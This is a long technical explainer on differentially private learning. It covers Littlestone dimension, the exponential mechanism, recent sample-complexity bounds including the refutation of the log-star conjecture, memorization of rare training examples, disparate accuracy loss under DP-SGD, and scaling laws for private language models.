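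Private learning depends on another number, the Littlestone dimension (L), which is defined by a guessing game called online learning. An opponent presents readings one at a time, the learner guesses whether each patient is ill, and the opponent announces the answer. The opponent can make up the answers during the game, as long as some rule in the class fits all of them. L is the number of mistakes the opponent can force the best learner to make.

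With 1,023 possible readings there are 1,024 different cut-offs. The opponent presents the middle reading and declares the learner's guess wrong, which leaves 512 cut-offs. Repeating this until one cut-off remains forces 10 mistakes. With N readings, L is about log₂ N. On the real line there is always another number between any two, so the opponent never runs out of cut-offs and L is infinite.

### A weighted lottery over rules

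Private PAC learning dates from 2008. In the full version of that work, *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2013), there is a private learner for every finite class. A non-private learner would return the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training set, but a single record can change which rule that is. The private learner uses the exponential mechanism instead, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar had developed for auctions. It picks a rule h at random, with probability proportional to

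e^(−ε·m(h)/2),

where m(h) is the number of mistakes h makes on the training set. At ε = 1, a rule with ten more mistakes than the best one is about 150 times less likely.

Replacing one record changes each m(h) by at most 1, so each rule's weight, and therefore the sum of all the weights, changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). A rule's probability is its weight divided by the sum, so it changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as pure differential privacy requires.

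A rule with k more mistakes than the best one has a probability of at most e^(−εk/2). If the class H contains |H| rules, the chance of picking any rule that bad is at most |H|·e^(−εk/2). Setting this equal to β gives

k = (2/ε) · ln(|H|/β).

For 2^20 candidate rules (about a million), ε = 1 and 95% confidence, k is 2 × (13.9 + 3.0), or about 34. The chosen rule makes at most about 34 more mistakes on the training set than the best rule does. That is about 0.34% of a training set of 10,000 examples, but about 34% of a set of 100. Doubling the number of rules adds 1.4 to k, whereas lowering ε to 0.1 raises k to 337.

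The rule must also do well on new patients. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues show that this takes a number of examples proportional to log|H|/(εα), compared with log|H|/α for the corresponding non-private method. If no rule in the class is perfect and the learner only has to come within α of the best one, the non-private method needs about log|H|/α² examples. Privacy then increases the order of this bound only if ε is smaller than α. A hospital that accepts 10% excess error can therefore use ε = 0.1 and need at most a constant factor more data.

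Some tasks need far more records if patients don't trust the hospital and randomise their own records. In a task called parity, each record contains the answers to k yes-or-no questions, and the label depends on whether an unknown subset of those questions has an odd number of yeses. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues give a private learner for a trusted hospital that needs roughly 1/ε times as many records as a non-private one. For learners that see only randomised records, the number needed grows exponentially with k.

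### Why real-valued cut-offs are impossible

The log|H| bound is finite only for finite classes, and even for those it can be far above the number of records needed without privacy. With N possible readings, the bound grows like log N, while a non-private learner needs at most 29 records for every N.

Some of this growth is unavoidable. As Joseph (2020) recounts in the survey *Differentially Private PAC Learning*, Vitaly Feldman and David Xiao proved that every learner with pure differential privacy needs at least on the order of L examples, which is log₂ N for cut-offs. With approximate differential privacy, which allows a small δ, learners need far fewer examples. The requirement grows roughly like log* N, the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from N, to reach 1 or less. log* N is 5 when N is a million and still 5 when N is 2^65,536, a number with nearly 20,000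 digits.

It does keep growing, though, as Mark Bun, Kobbi Nissim, Uri Stemmer and Salil Vadhan proved in 2015. A private learner of cut-offs must be able to do something simpler, which is to name a number between the lowest and highest readings in its training set. (If the lower half of the patients are healthy and the upper half ill, any cut-off outside that range is wrong about half of them.) Suppose an algorithm can do this privately with n + 1 records on a very fine scale. It can then be used to do the same with n records on a much coarser one:

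1. Take n whole numbers between 1 and 1,000.
2. Draw a random string of 1,000 digits, using a large base so that two digits rarely match by chance. For each whole number x, write a new string that copies the first x digits of the random one and continues with fresh random digits.
3. Give the algorithm all n new strings plus the original, treating each as one very long number. Count how many leading digits of its output match the original string.

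All n + 1 strings share their first m digits, where m is the smallest x, so every number between them shares those digits too. The digit just after position x, for the largest x, depends on only one record, the original string, so a private algorithm can't reliably reproduce it. The count therefore almost always falls between the smallest x and the largest, which solves the coarse problem.

The number of values on the fine scale is exponential in the number on the coarse one, so each extra record allows at most an exponential increase in the number of possible readings. Learning with N possible readings therefore takes at least on the order of log* N records. This proof applies to learners that return a cut-off. Noga Alon, Roi Livni, Maryanthe Malliaris and Shay Moran later extended the bound to learners that may return any model.

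The real line contains arbitrarily fine scales, so no finite number of records is enough to learn real-valued cut-offs privately, whereas 29 records were enough without privacy. Actual databases avoid the problem because they store numbers with limited precision. A 64-bit number has at most 2^64 values, for which log* is again 5. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) point out in *Invited Open Problem* that classes are finite in any realistic model of computing, so a private learner always exists. The practical question is how many examples it needs.

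### Finite Littlestone dimension

The result for cut-offs also gives a lower bound for every other class. Alon, Livni, Malliaris and Moran used a theorem from model theory, a branch of logic, to show that any class with Littlestone dimension L contains about log L rules that behave like cut-offs on some set of records. A private learner for the class must also be able to learn those cut-offs, so it needs at least on the order of log* L examples, and no finite number is enough if L is infinite.

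Mark Bun, Roi Livni and Shay Moran proved the converse in 2020, showing that a private learner exists if L is finite. They turn a good player of the guessing game into a learner that often returns exactly the same model when run on fresh training sets. The private algorithm splits the records into many groups, runs this learner on each, and privately selects a model that the learner returned for many of the groups. One record can affect only one group's result. So a class is learnable under approximate differential privacy exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. This is surprising because the guessing game has nothing to do with privacy.

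The 2020 proof used a number of examples doubly exponential in L. This was reduced to about L⁶ by Badih Ghazi and colleagues in 2021, and to about L⁵ by Lyu (2025) in *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited*. Lyu's algorithm, which refines the earlier one, trains a separate "teacher" on each group of records and uses the teachers' disagreements. If the best predictors for two teachers' remaining rules disagree about some record, then assigning that record either label lowers the Littlestone dimension of the rules the two teachers share. The dimension can fall only about L times before the problem is solved.

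In October 2026, *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, 2026) lowered the bound to order L log L. The last column of the table leaves out constants and other factors.

| Year | Result | Examples grow like | Rough size at L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Bun, Livni and Moran | 2^(2^O(L)) | A number with over 300,000 digits |
| 2021 | Ghazi and colleagues | L⁶ | 64,000,000 |
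| 2025 | Lyu | L⁵ | 3,200,000 |
| 2026 | Moran and Yan | L log L | 60 |

### Ranking the candidates

The exponential mechanism needs a finite list of candidates that is fixed before anyone looks at the data. An infinite class doesn't provide one, so Moran and Yan build the list from the training set. A candidate may then be on the list only because of one patient's record. If that record is removed, the candidate disappears and the mechanism can no longer output it. Pure differential privacy forbids this, but approximate differential privacy allows it if the candidates that could disappear have a total probability of at most δ.

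A geometric example shows how they achieve this. Each record is a point in a space with many dimensions. It is positive if it lies in a particular unknown subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, and negative otherwise. The candidates are the subspaces that the positive records in the training set span. Each candidate scores one point for every positive record it contains, plus a bonus for every dimension it lacks. At ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the bonus is about 33 points per dimension, so a plane must contain about 33 more positive records than a line to be equally likely to be chosen.

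Suppose that a plane is on the list only because of patient 17. All the other positive records in that plane must lie on a single line, because otherwise they would span the plane without patient 17. That line is also on the list, and it contains every positive record in the plane except patient 17's. Because of the bonus, the line is 8 million times as likely as the plane. Each line lies in only one such plane, the one that passes through patient 17's point. The same comparison works in higher dimensions, so all the candidates that depend on patient 17 together have a probability of at most one in 8 million, well within δ.

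The mechanism sometimes chooses a subspace that is too small. This adds a few dozen mistakes per dimension to the usual error from choosing from a list, so the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the dimension of the subspace, as it does without privacy.

Other classes have no geometry, so Moran and Yan define an abstract rank, which measures how much of the Littlestone dimension is left after fixing a predictor's labels on a few records. One example is the class of rules that each label exactly one of infinitely many possible records positive. The predictor that labels everything negative has rank 1, because fixing a few of its labels still leaves infinitely many rules. Each rule in the class has rank 0, because fixing its one positive label leaves only that rule. The mechanism gives a bonus for rank, which favours predictors that don't depend on a particular record.

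Whenever removing a record makes a candidate disappear, another candidate of higher rank agrees with it on all the remaining records, just as the line did with the plane. But many disappearing candidates can now share a replacement, up to about 4(L + 1) for a difference of one rank. The bonus has to outweigh all of them, so it needs an extra term of order log L. Since ranks run from 0 to L, this term leads to the bound of L log L.

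No bound that depends only on L can be much better, because some classes have a VC dimension equal to L, and learning them takes on the order of L examples even without privacy.

### The log-star conjecture

For classes with a small VC dimension, however, L log L examples looked like far too many. Cut-offs need only about log* N examples, although their Littlestone dimension is log₂ N. Yan (2025) gave a nearly optimal learner for every class of VC dimension 1 in *An Õptimal Differentially Private PAC Learner for Concept Classes with VC Dimension 1*, and conjectured that the dependence on log* L holds in general, so that the number of examples needed is at most some polynomial in the VC dimension and log* L. Since log* L is at most 5 for any L that matters in practice, privacy would then never require very many more examples. Nissim and colleagues presented the question at a learning theory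 conference in the summer of 2026, noting the lack of evidence that private learning is much harder than ordinary learning.

Results on natural classes supported the optimistic view. A half-space is a rule that compares a weighted sum of k measurements with a cut-off. Learning one without privacy takes on the order of k examples. *Private Component-by-Component Learning* (Karni and Tsfadia, 2026) shows that about k^2.5 · log* N examples are enough with privacy when each measurement has N possible values. The best earlier bound with the same dependence on N had k^5.5 in place of k^2.5.

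In November 2026, Stemmer and Tsfadia, two of the three researchers who had posed the open problem, refuted the conjecture. *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* (2026) constructs, for every L ≥ 4, a class with VC dimension 2 and Littlestone dimension L that a private learner needs on the order of L log L examples to learn. This holds at ε = 1 if δ is at most n^(−1.1). If δ is as large as 1/n, their proof gives only order L. Even a polynomial in the VC dimension and log L is therefore too small to bound the number of examples needed. For these classes, Moran and Yan's upper bound is the best possible, up to a constant factor. Both teams used AI models to help work out their proofs.

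### A hidden sequence of sheets

The construction starts with a straight line on a sheet of paper. Each record is a point on the sheet and is positive exactly when it lies on the line. Two positive records determine the line, and the class of such lines has VC dimension 2.

A second sheet has the same line, shifted upwards by an unknown amount. Each record on this sheet consists of a point and a claimed shift, and is positive only if the claimed shift is correct and the point lies on the shifted line. If (1, 4) is positive on the first sheet, and (3, 11) with a claimed shift of 3 is positive on the second, then the shift is 3 and (3, 8) lies on the first line, which must be y = 2x + 2. A positive record on the second sheet therefore helps to find the first line, but knowing only the first line reveals nothing about the shift.

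The construction extends to a long sequence of sheets, in which every record carries all the shifts up to its own sheet. The VC dimension stays at 2, because two positive records determine everything on the higher of their two sheets and on all earlier sheets. But in the guessing game, each new sheet adds an unknown shift and lets the opponent force another mistake. The Littlestone dimension therefore grows with the number of sheets.

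This version is still easy to learn privately, because the learner can translate every record back to the first sheet and then find just one line. Stemmer and Tsfadia prevent this by hiding the sequence. They create a huge public collection of sheets, each named after a set of words. The training records come from a secret sequence of m = L − 2 sheets, where each sheet's set contains the previous one's. Each record includes the name of its sheet and can be translated only to sheets whose sets lie inside its own. Most sheets could belong to many different sequences, so the learner no longer has a publicly known sheet to which it can translate every record.

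Naming any word in the last and largest set of the sequence is trivial without privacy, because every word on every record's sheet is in that set, but it is hard to do privately. Each word in the last set first appears at some level of the sequence, and only a small share of the records come from that level. If someone deletes those records, (m + 1)⁴ different sheets could equally well be the missing one, and each would add different new words. An algorithm that runs on the remaining records therefore names a word that first appears at that level with probability at most 1/(m + 1)⁴.

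At ε = 1, group privacy implies that restoring k deleted records can raise this probability by at most a factor of e^k, plus a small term for δ. Unless k grows at least as fast as log m, the chance of succeeding at all m levels is close to zero. The learner therefore needs on the order of m log m records across the m levels.

The remaining step is to show that an accurate model reveals such a word. Suppose a tester knows only the names of the sheets in the sample, makes up the lines and shifts, and trains the learner on the resulting records. The shifts depend on secret numbers, one for each sheet in the collection. For each sheet, the tester then tries other values of its number and checks whether the model's predictions fit the original value best.

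If a sheet shares no words with the last set, changing its number scrambles the lines on the hidden sheets. An accurate model then fits only the original value, and the tester rules the sheet out. The last sheet's number affects none of the training records, so the model can't fit its original value better than any other, and this sheet survives the test with probability above 99%. With high probability, every surviving sheet shares a word with the last set. The words' regular structure lets the tester assemble a word from the last set, letter by letter. This procedure only post-processes a private model, so it is private too, and it can't succeed with too few records.

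For 10% error with 90% confidence, ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the inequality in the proof requires nearly 1,600 records at L = 102 and nearly 24,000 at L = 1,002. Without privacy, about 110 records are enough for every L, because two well-chosen positive records determine all the predictions a learner needs to make. The ratio of records needed with privacy to records needed without it grows without limit as L increases.

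### Open questions and computing time

These classes are artificial and extremely large. The number of sheets grows with L like a tower of exponentials. Stemmer and Tsfadia also construct smaller classes of VC dimension 2, which take at least on the order of log log log|H| examples to learn privately. With base-2 logarithms, this reaches 10 only when the class has 2^(2^1,024) rules. The exponential mechanism gives an upper bound of log|H|, and the number of examples needed for the hardest classes of a given size could be anywhere between the two bounds. So the refutation rules out a general theorem that private learning needs few extra examples, but it doesn't show that private learning needs many more for any class that people use.

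For half-spaces, the gap is much smaller but has not been closed. The best general lower bound is of order k + log* N, far below the upper bound of k^2.5 · log* N when there are many measurements.

Without privacy, the VC dimension determines how many examples a class needs, but no known quantity does this under approximate differential privacy. Prathamesh Dharangutte and Amartya Sanyal found classes with the same VC dimension and the same Littlestone dimension whose private sample complexities differ by a polynomial factor. A formula accurate for every class would therefore need to include something besides these two dimensions.

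All of these bounds apply only to the number of examples, not to computing time. The exponential mechanism can easily score a million rules. A class of 2^300 rules needs only about 15 times as many examples, but no computer could score that many rules one by one. Moran and Yan also don't claim that their learner runs efficiently.

Privacy doesn't always make computation harder. The private parity learner for a trusted hospital takes about as long as a non-private one. But *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (Bun, Cohen and Desai, 2024) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, no general method can turn every efficient player of the guessing game into an efficient private learner.

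## Must an accurate model memorise some of its training data?

The classes that require so much data to learn privately in the log-star refutation are artificial. Ordinary data causes a different problem because much of it consists of rare cases. A hospital with a million records may have only one patient with a particular combination of symptoms. To diagnose the next such patient correctly, a model has to learn from that one record, but differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the model.

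### Labels that only one record can teach

Neural networks typically reach 95–100% accuracy on their training data but often only 50–80% on new data, according to *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019). Large datasets always contain some oddities and wrong labels, so networks that fit nearly all their training data must be fitting those too. Standard theories of overfitting don't explain why that would help.

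Feldman measures how far a model memorises a label by comparing training with and without the example:

memorization of example i = Pr[right about i, if trained with i] − Pr[right about i, if trained without i].

For the hospital's lookup table, this value is 1 for every ill patient, because the table would answer "no disease" without their record, and 0 for every healthy patient. The average over the 1,000 patients is 0.5, which equals the table's generalisation gap of 50 points. Feldman proves that the average and the gap are always equal in expectation, apart from a small correction because one of the two training sets has one record fewer. A large gap therefore means that the model has memorised many labels.

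### The long tail

Feldman attributes this to the "long tail" of many datasets, the rare cases that together make up a large share of the data. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species, angles and backgrounds, and most combinations are uncommon. He models the population as a mixture of subgroups and assumes that a learner can't predict well on some of them until it has trained on an example from that subgroup.

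Suppose half of a hospital's patients come from 500 subgroups, each making up one in 1,000 patients. Everyone in a subgroup has the same diagnosis, which is equally likely to be either of two, and knowing one subgroup's diagnosis doesn't help predict another's. The other half of the patients each have a condition that no one else shares.

Among 1,000 training patients, about 184 will be the only representative of an uncommon subgroup, and about 500 will be one of a kind. If the model memorises the diagnoses of the 184, it will be right about everyone in their subgroups, who make up 18.4% of future patients. Guessing would get half of them wrong, so memorising lowers the error by 9.2 percentage points. Memorising the other 500 diagnoses doesn't lower the error, because nobody like those patients will ever come in again. But the hospital can't tell the two groups apart, since each of the 684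 patients is the only one of their kind in the data, so the model has to memorise all 684 diagnoses to get the benefit.

Feldman's theorem makes this general:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + q × (expected number of one-off examples that the model gets wrong).

Here q is the expected share of the population in a subgroup, given that exactly one example of it appeared in the training set. For the hospital, q is 184/684 × 1/1,000, or about 0.00027. A model that guesses gets 342 of the 684 wrong, which again adds 342 × q, or 9.2 percentage points, to its error.

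For a more realistic case, Feldman uses the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subgroup is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup, and q is about 0.47/n. If there are ten equally likely labels, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a learner that fits none of the one-off examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher. The size of this gap depends on how much of the population belongs to subgroups with a frequency of around 1/n. If there are hardly any such subgroups, memorising one-off examples barely reduces the error.

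The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. The learner should fit the label on a one-off example if that label is more likely to be right than any other label, even though some such labels will be wrong. It can ignore a wrong label if the example has many correctly labelled neighbours. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising can make a model worse when many labels are wrong.

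The theorem also assumes that fitting an example changes the model's answers for the rest of its subgroup. Without this link, fitting one patient would not help the model with similar patients. Feldman proves that the link exists for linear classifiers when there are many features and the subgroups are distinct enough. For deep networks, he argues only that it is likely.

### Tasks that require whole records

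A diagnosis can be stored as a single bit, but the model must also recognise which patients it applies to. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) prove that this can require memorising a large part of a patient's record, including details irrelevant to the task.

In one of their tasks, each record belongs to a group and consists of d yes-or-no features. Each group has fixed values for a small random selection of the features, and the rest are set by coin toss. The learner has to predict which group a new record belongs to. Their experiments used 500 groups, 500 training records and 1,000 features, of which about 170 were fixed in each group.

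With only one record from a group, the learner can't tell which 170 features matter, so it can only count how many features a new record shares with the stored one. Two records from the same group agree on about 585 features, while two from different groups agree on about 500, give or take 16, which is a clear difference. If the model had kept only 100 features, the counts would be about 58 and 50, give or take 5. With over 300 groups in the training data, a dozen or so wrong groups would then match as well as the right one. The model therefore has to keep a large share of the features, although 83% of them are random.

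Brown and colleagues prove that every learner with close to the lowest possible error on this task must retain a constant fraction of the nd bits in its training set. This bound on excess memorization leaves out what the model has learned about the groups. Someone who already knew the groups could write down a much shorter accurate model, whose length per record would grow only with the logarithm of d.

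The other task resembles predicting text. Each group has a hidden string of bits, and a training example is a noisy copy of the beginning of that string, cut off at a random point. The model must predict the next bit of another such piece. Since that bit can be at any position, the model can't safely discard any part of the training example. As the error approaches the lowest possible, the model must retain nearly all the information in the one-off examples, including the noise.

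Information in a model may be hard to extract, so Brown and colleagues also attacked logistic regression models and small neural networks that they had trained on the task with 1,000 features. Their attacker could query the model but not inspect it, and knew the label of a group with a single training record. The better of two simple attacks recovered practically every bit of that record from logistic regression and 97.7% of the bits from the neural networks. After about 750 training steps, one of the networks still misclassified almost every new record from such groups, but the attack could already recover almost 90% of the bits.

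### Strong data processing inequalities

The bound for whole records depends on groups that appear only once. With 1,000 equally common groups and 1,000 records, about 368 groups appear once. With 20,000 records, almost certainly none do, and the bound becomes uninformative. Feldman and colleagues extend the theory to groups with several examples and to other kinds of data in the 2025 paper that defines excess memorization.

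They study the simpler question of whether a new record belongs to a particular group or comes from a general background population. Their main tool refines the linkage inequality, which for mutual information is usually called the data processing inequality. By that inequality, a message that depends on A only through B can't contain more information about A than about B. Under a strong data processing inequality, it must contain less, by at least a fixed factor. Suppose B is a copy of a random bit A that is wrong 25% of the time. The correlation between them is 0.5, and the factor is its square, 0.25. Any message based on B then has at most a quarter as much information about A as about B.

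For a learning algorithm, B is the training set and the message is the model. For example, let each record have 10,000 normally distributed features, each with a correlation of 0.2 with the group's typical profile θ. Two records from the same group then have a correlation of only 0.2², or 0.04, on each feature, but 10,000 features are enough to recognise the group from one training record with an error of about 2%. Now suppose we want an error of at most 10%.

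1. The model must contain information about a new record from the group, or it couldn't tell it from the background. For an error of α, it needs at least (1 − 2α) ln((1 − α)/α) nats, which is 1.76 nats at α = 10%.
2. The model knows about the new record only through the training set S. If ρ is the factor for this link, the model W has at most ρ times as much information about the new record as about S. For one training record, ρ is 0.04², or 0.0016, so I(W;S) must be at least 1.76/0.0016, or about 1,100 nats.
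3. Some of this is legitimate knowledge about the group. If τ is the factor linking the profile θ to the training set, this part is at most τ · I(W;S). Here τ is 0.2², or 0.04, so at least 96% of the information is excess memorization.

The model must therefore hold about 1,055 nats, or 1,520 bits, about one person's record beyond anything it has learned about the group. In general, for any fixed error below 50%,

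excess memorization ≥ a constant × (1 − τ)/ρ.

The inequality requires so much memorization because a single record gives so little information about the next one. The model needs less than two nats of information about the new patient, but there is no way to tell in advance which details of the old record will help, so the model has to store a great many of them.

Known inequalities of this kind mostly concern pairs of single records. To apply them to a training set of n records, Feldman and colleagues find a single quantity from which someone could recreate the whole set, at least approximately, without knowing θ. For normal distributions, this quantity is the average of the records.

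### Why more examples reduce the need

For the normally distributed groups, (1 − τ)/ρ is (1 − λ²)/(λ⁴n), where λ is the correlation with the profile and n is the number of training records from the group. Feldman and colleagues set λ to a constant times d^(−1/4), just large enough for one record to be sufficient, so the bound is of order d/n. In the example, having ten records instead of one reduces the minimum from 1,520 bits to 152.

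A simple algorithm comes close to this bound when n is well below √d. It averages the records and keeps only about d/n of the features, up to logarithmic factors. Averaging cancels much of the variation between individuals, so each averaged feature is more informative about the group and the model needs fewer features. The lower bound applies to every algorithm, so reducing memorization below it requires more data or a larger error.

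Yes-or-no features with the same weak correlation behave similarly up to about √d records. With somewhat more records, a majority vote on each feature recovers the group's profile almost exactly. The model can then store the profile, which is knowledge about the population, and excess memorization falls to nearly zero.

In the task where some features are fixed and the rest are coin tosses, the requirement falls much faster, as d/2^(2n). If 200 of 10,000 features are fixed, a single record doesn't show which ones. After five records, the learner can discard every feature that has varied. Only about one in 16 of the coin tosses will have come out the same every time, so about 800 candidates remain, including the 200 fixed features. A larger share of the remaining features is useful, so the model can recognise the group from far fewer of them. Going from one record to five divides the requirement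 by 256, compared with 5 for the normally distributed groups.

For a population with many groups, the memorisation requirements add up, and each group's contribution depends on how many examples it has. If there are k equally common groups and k log k records, most groups have around log k records and hardly any have only one. For the normally distributed groups, the total requirement is still a constant fraction of all the bits in the training set, up to logarithmic factors, so memorisation can still be necessary when every group appears several times.

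### The cost of privacy for rare groups

Differential privacy limits how well a model can fit a one-off example. Suppose a subgroup's correct label is equally likely to be any of ten, and the other records offer no clue. Changing the label on the subgroup's only record changes the probability of any prediction by a factor of at most e^ε, plus δ. Averaged over the ten possible labels, the model's chance of predicting correctly is therefore at most e^ε/10 + δ. For a subgroup with k records, group privacy raises the limit to e^(kε)/10 when δ is zero.

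| Records from the subgroup | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 16% | 27% |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 74% |
| 5 | 16% | No limit | No limit |
| 10 | 27% | No limit | No limit |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so at ε = 0.1 a single record is almost worthless.

Feldman uses this to explain why privacy can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. His example has ten labels and Zipf-distributed subgroups, with ε of about 1.8 and negligible δ. The last column includes only the loss on one-off examples.

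| Group | Training examples | Subgroups | Lowest possible error | Added by privacy, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| Small | 10,000 | 5,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| Large but more varied | 50,000 | 25,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

The small and varied groups already have higher errors without privacy, and privacy increases their errors by more than twice as much as the first group's.

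Recognising a group can be even harder for a private learner than fitting its label. Bun and Steinke showed that a model with pure differential privacy at ε = 1 can hold at most half a nat of excess information per record. In the example with 10,000 normally distributed features, n records therefore allow at most n/2 nats, while an error of 10% requires at least 1,055/n nats. To satisfy both bounds, a private learner needs at least 46 people from the group, while an ordinary learner needs one. At ε = 0.1, the private learner needs at least 460.

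Brown and colleagues point out that the records an accurate model must memorise are the ones most likely to be sensitive, because each belongs to the only member of a small group in the training data and includes that member's peculiar details.

### What happens when memorised images are removed

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the long-tail argument on standard image datasets. Measuring memorisation directly would take millions of training runs, because the network would have to be retrained many times without each image. They instead trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks per dataset, each on a random 70% of the images. For every image, they compared the networks trained on it with those trained without it.

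In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them reduced accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The memorised images therefore contributed modestly more to accuracy than randomly chosen ones.

More specifically, the theory predicts that many memorised images should each help with one or two particular test images. To check this, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images in which the network had memorised the training image and training on it raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. Most of the test images in these pairs depended on only one training image.

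They then retrained the network on CIFAR-100 without the training images from the pairs, at most 1,015 of the 50,000. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images from the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. This is good evidence that the removed images matter because they resemble particular test images.

Some of the effect comes from how people collected the datasets. When the influence was above 40 points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs, a particular problem in CIFAR-100. A hospital wouldn't normally get a near-copy of a past patient. But more than 80% of the influences were below that level, and most of those pairs were similar but didn't come from the same series.

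These experiments used only images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first to test the theory on language tasks. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, adds that a network is likely to memorise every example from the tail, but that some of these examples have no noticeable effect on any test example. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

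### Unequal losses in private training

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) measured how DP-SGD affects groups of different sizes. In their clearest experiment, they trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. The network trained with DP-SGD had ε = 6.23 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Training | Accuracy on "2" | Accuracy on "8" |
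|---|---|---|
| Without privacy | 99% | 97% |
| With DP-SGD | 98% | 77% |

*Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) uses a measure of unequal harm from Esipova and colleagues, which compares how much accuracy each group loses when privacy is added. Here accuracy falls by 20 points for the 8s and one point for the 2s, a difference of 19.

The unequal loss also appeared in less artificial tasks. When only 500 of 30,000 training photographs showed people with darker skin, private training reduced the accuracy of gender classification more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones. In a test on tweets, it reduced accuracy more for the 1,000 in African-American English than for the 60,000 in standard American English. Group size wasn't the only factor, because the private model still classified reptiles well even though they were fairly rare in a set of plant and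 animal photographs.

The results agree with the direction of the long-tail argument, but the theorems don't explain the size of the loss. With 500 examples and ε = 6.23, group privacy places no useful limit on how well a network can learn to recognise an 8. Much of the loss must therefore come from how DP-SGD works. A random batch of 256 contained only two or three 8s, and their gradients were much longer at the start of training, so clipping shortened them more. Clipping alone reduced accuracy on the 8s to 93%, and clipping with noise reduced it to 77%.

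A better training method might therefore recover some of the loss, as the experiments with a minimum clipping level suggest. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) also treats the unequal loss as preventable by changing the algorithm. However, some usual remedies for rare classes don't carry over directly. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that repeating rare examples or giving them more weight breaks the limit on each example's influence, which the privacy guarantee relies on.

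### How much memorization is avoidable?

Networks also memorise when doing so doesn't make them more accurate on new data. Feldman cites an experiment in which a network trained on randomly labelled ImageNet pictures got only 9% of its training labels wrong, but had an error rate of 99.9% on new pictures. Memorisation by a network is therefore not evidence that accuracy required it.

In 2017, Devansh Arpit and colleagues went further and argued that memorisation isn't necessary for learning. They found that some standard ways of restraining a network make it worse at fitting random labels but hardly affect its accuracy on real ones. Feldman replies that almost all of their restrained networks still fitted the real training labels nearly perfectly but were at most 78% accurate on new data, so they were memorising. Only two techniques noticeably lowered training accuracy, to around 97%, and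 with those two, networks that were worse at fitting random labels were also less accurate on new data. The experiment therefore shows that networks can memorise less than they are able to, but not that they can learn without memorising.

The lower bounds for whole records are harder to apply to real data. They assume that the groups are independent, so that knowing about one gives no information about another. But if a rare disease resembles a common one, a model can learn most of what it needs about the rare one from the common one. Brown and colleagues call independence a significant simplification for language and images, though they expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* also says it is unclear whether the results extend to more typical datasets.

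The bounds count the information a model retains, but the model could hold it in a form that no feasible computation can extract. The bounds therefore don't establish that an attacker could recover anyone's record. The successful attacks on small models used artificial data, and the attacker already knew which groups had only one record. This is limited reassurance for someone deciding whether to release a model, because differential privacy guarantees protection against every attack, and a model that retains 1,520 bits of one person's record can't meet that guarantee at a small ε.

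Feldman suggests that a designer could use a weaker privacy parameter for the groups that lose the most accuracy, if the benefit to them justifies the added risk. Those groups would then get less protection than everyone else. Collecting more records from them avoids that choice, but for a very rare disease there may be no more patients to find.

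## How much do private language models lose?

Text is easier to collect than records of a rare disease. A language model can train on billions of sequences, which reduces the effect of the privacy noise, but training also adds noise to each of its millions or billions of parameters. The error bounds for convex losses don't apply to neural networks, so researchers have to measure how much performance the models lose overall.

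Researchers usually measure how well a language model predicts text by its cross-entropy loss. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, the model gives some probability p to the token that actually appears there, and the loss is the average of −ln p. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10, so the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick from ten equally likely tokens.

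### Predicting the loss

Large private models are too expensive to design by trial and error. Engineers who train ordinary models use scaling laws, formulas fitted to small training runs, to predict the loss of larger runs. McKenna and colleagues developed scaling laws for private training using BERT, a family of models that fill in blanked-out words. Their models had between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters and trained on a dataset of about 3.3 billion words.

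A direct approach would need separate experiments for every combination of ε, dataset size, batch size and number of steps. McKenna and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the first three affect the loss almost entirely through the noise-batch ratio, the standard deviation of the noise in a batch's average gradient. Their method has two stages:

1. Train each model with batches of 1,024 sequences at 18 different noise-batch ratios, and record the loss every 100 steps, up to 128,000 steps. After some smoothing, this gives the loss for any model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio within the range.
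2. For any proposed ε, dataset size, batch size and number of steps, calculate the noise-batch ratio that DP-SGD would need, and look up the loss.

The second stage requires no training, so it could cover a huge number of settings, including batches of several hundred thousand sequences, which were never run. It compared settings that use the same number of arithmetic operations, which is roughly 6 × parameters × batch size × sequence length × steps.

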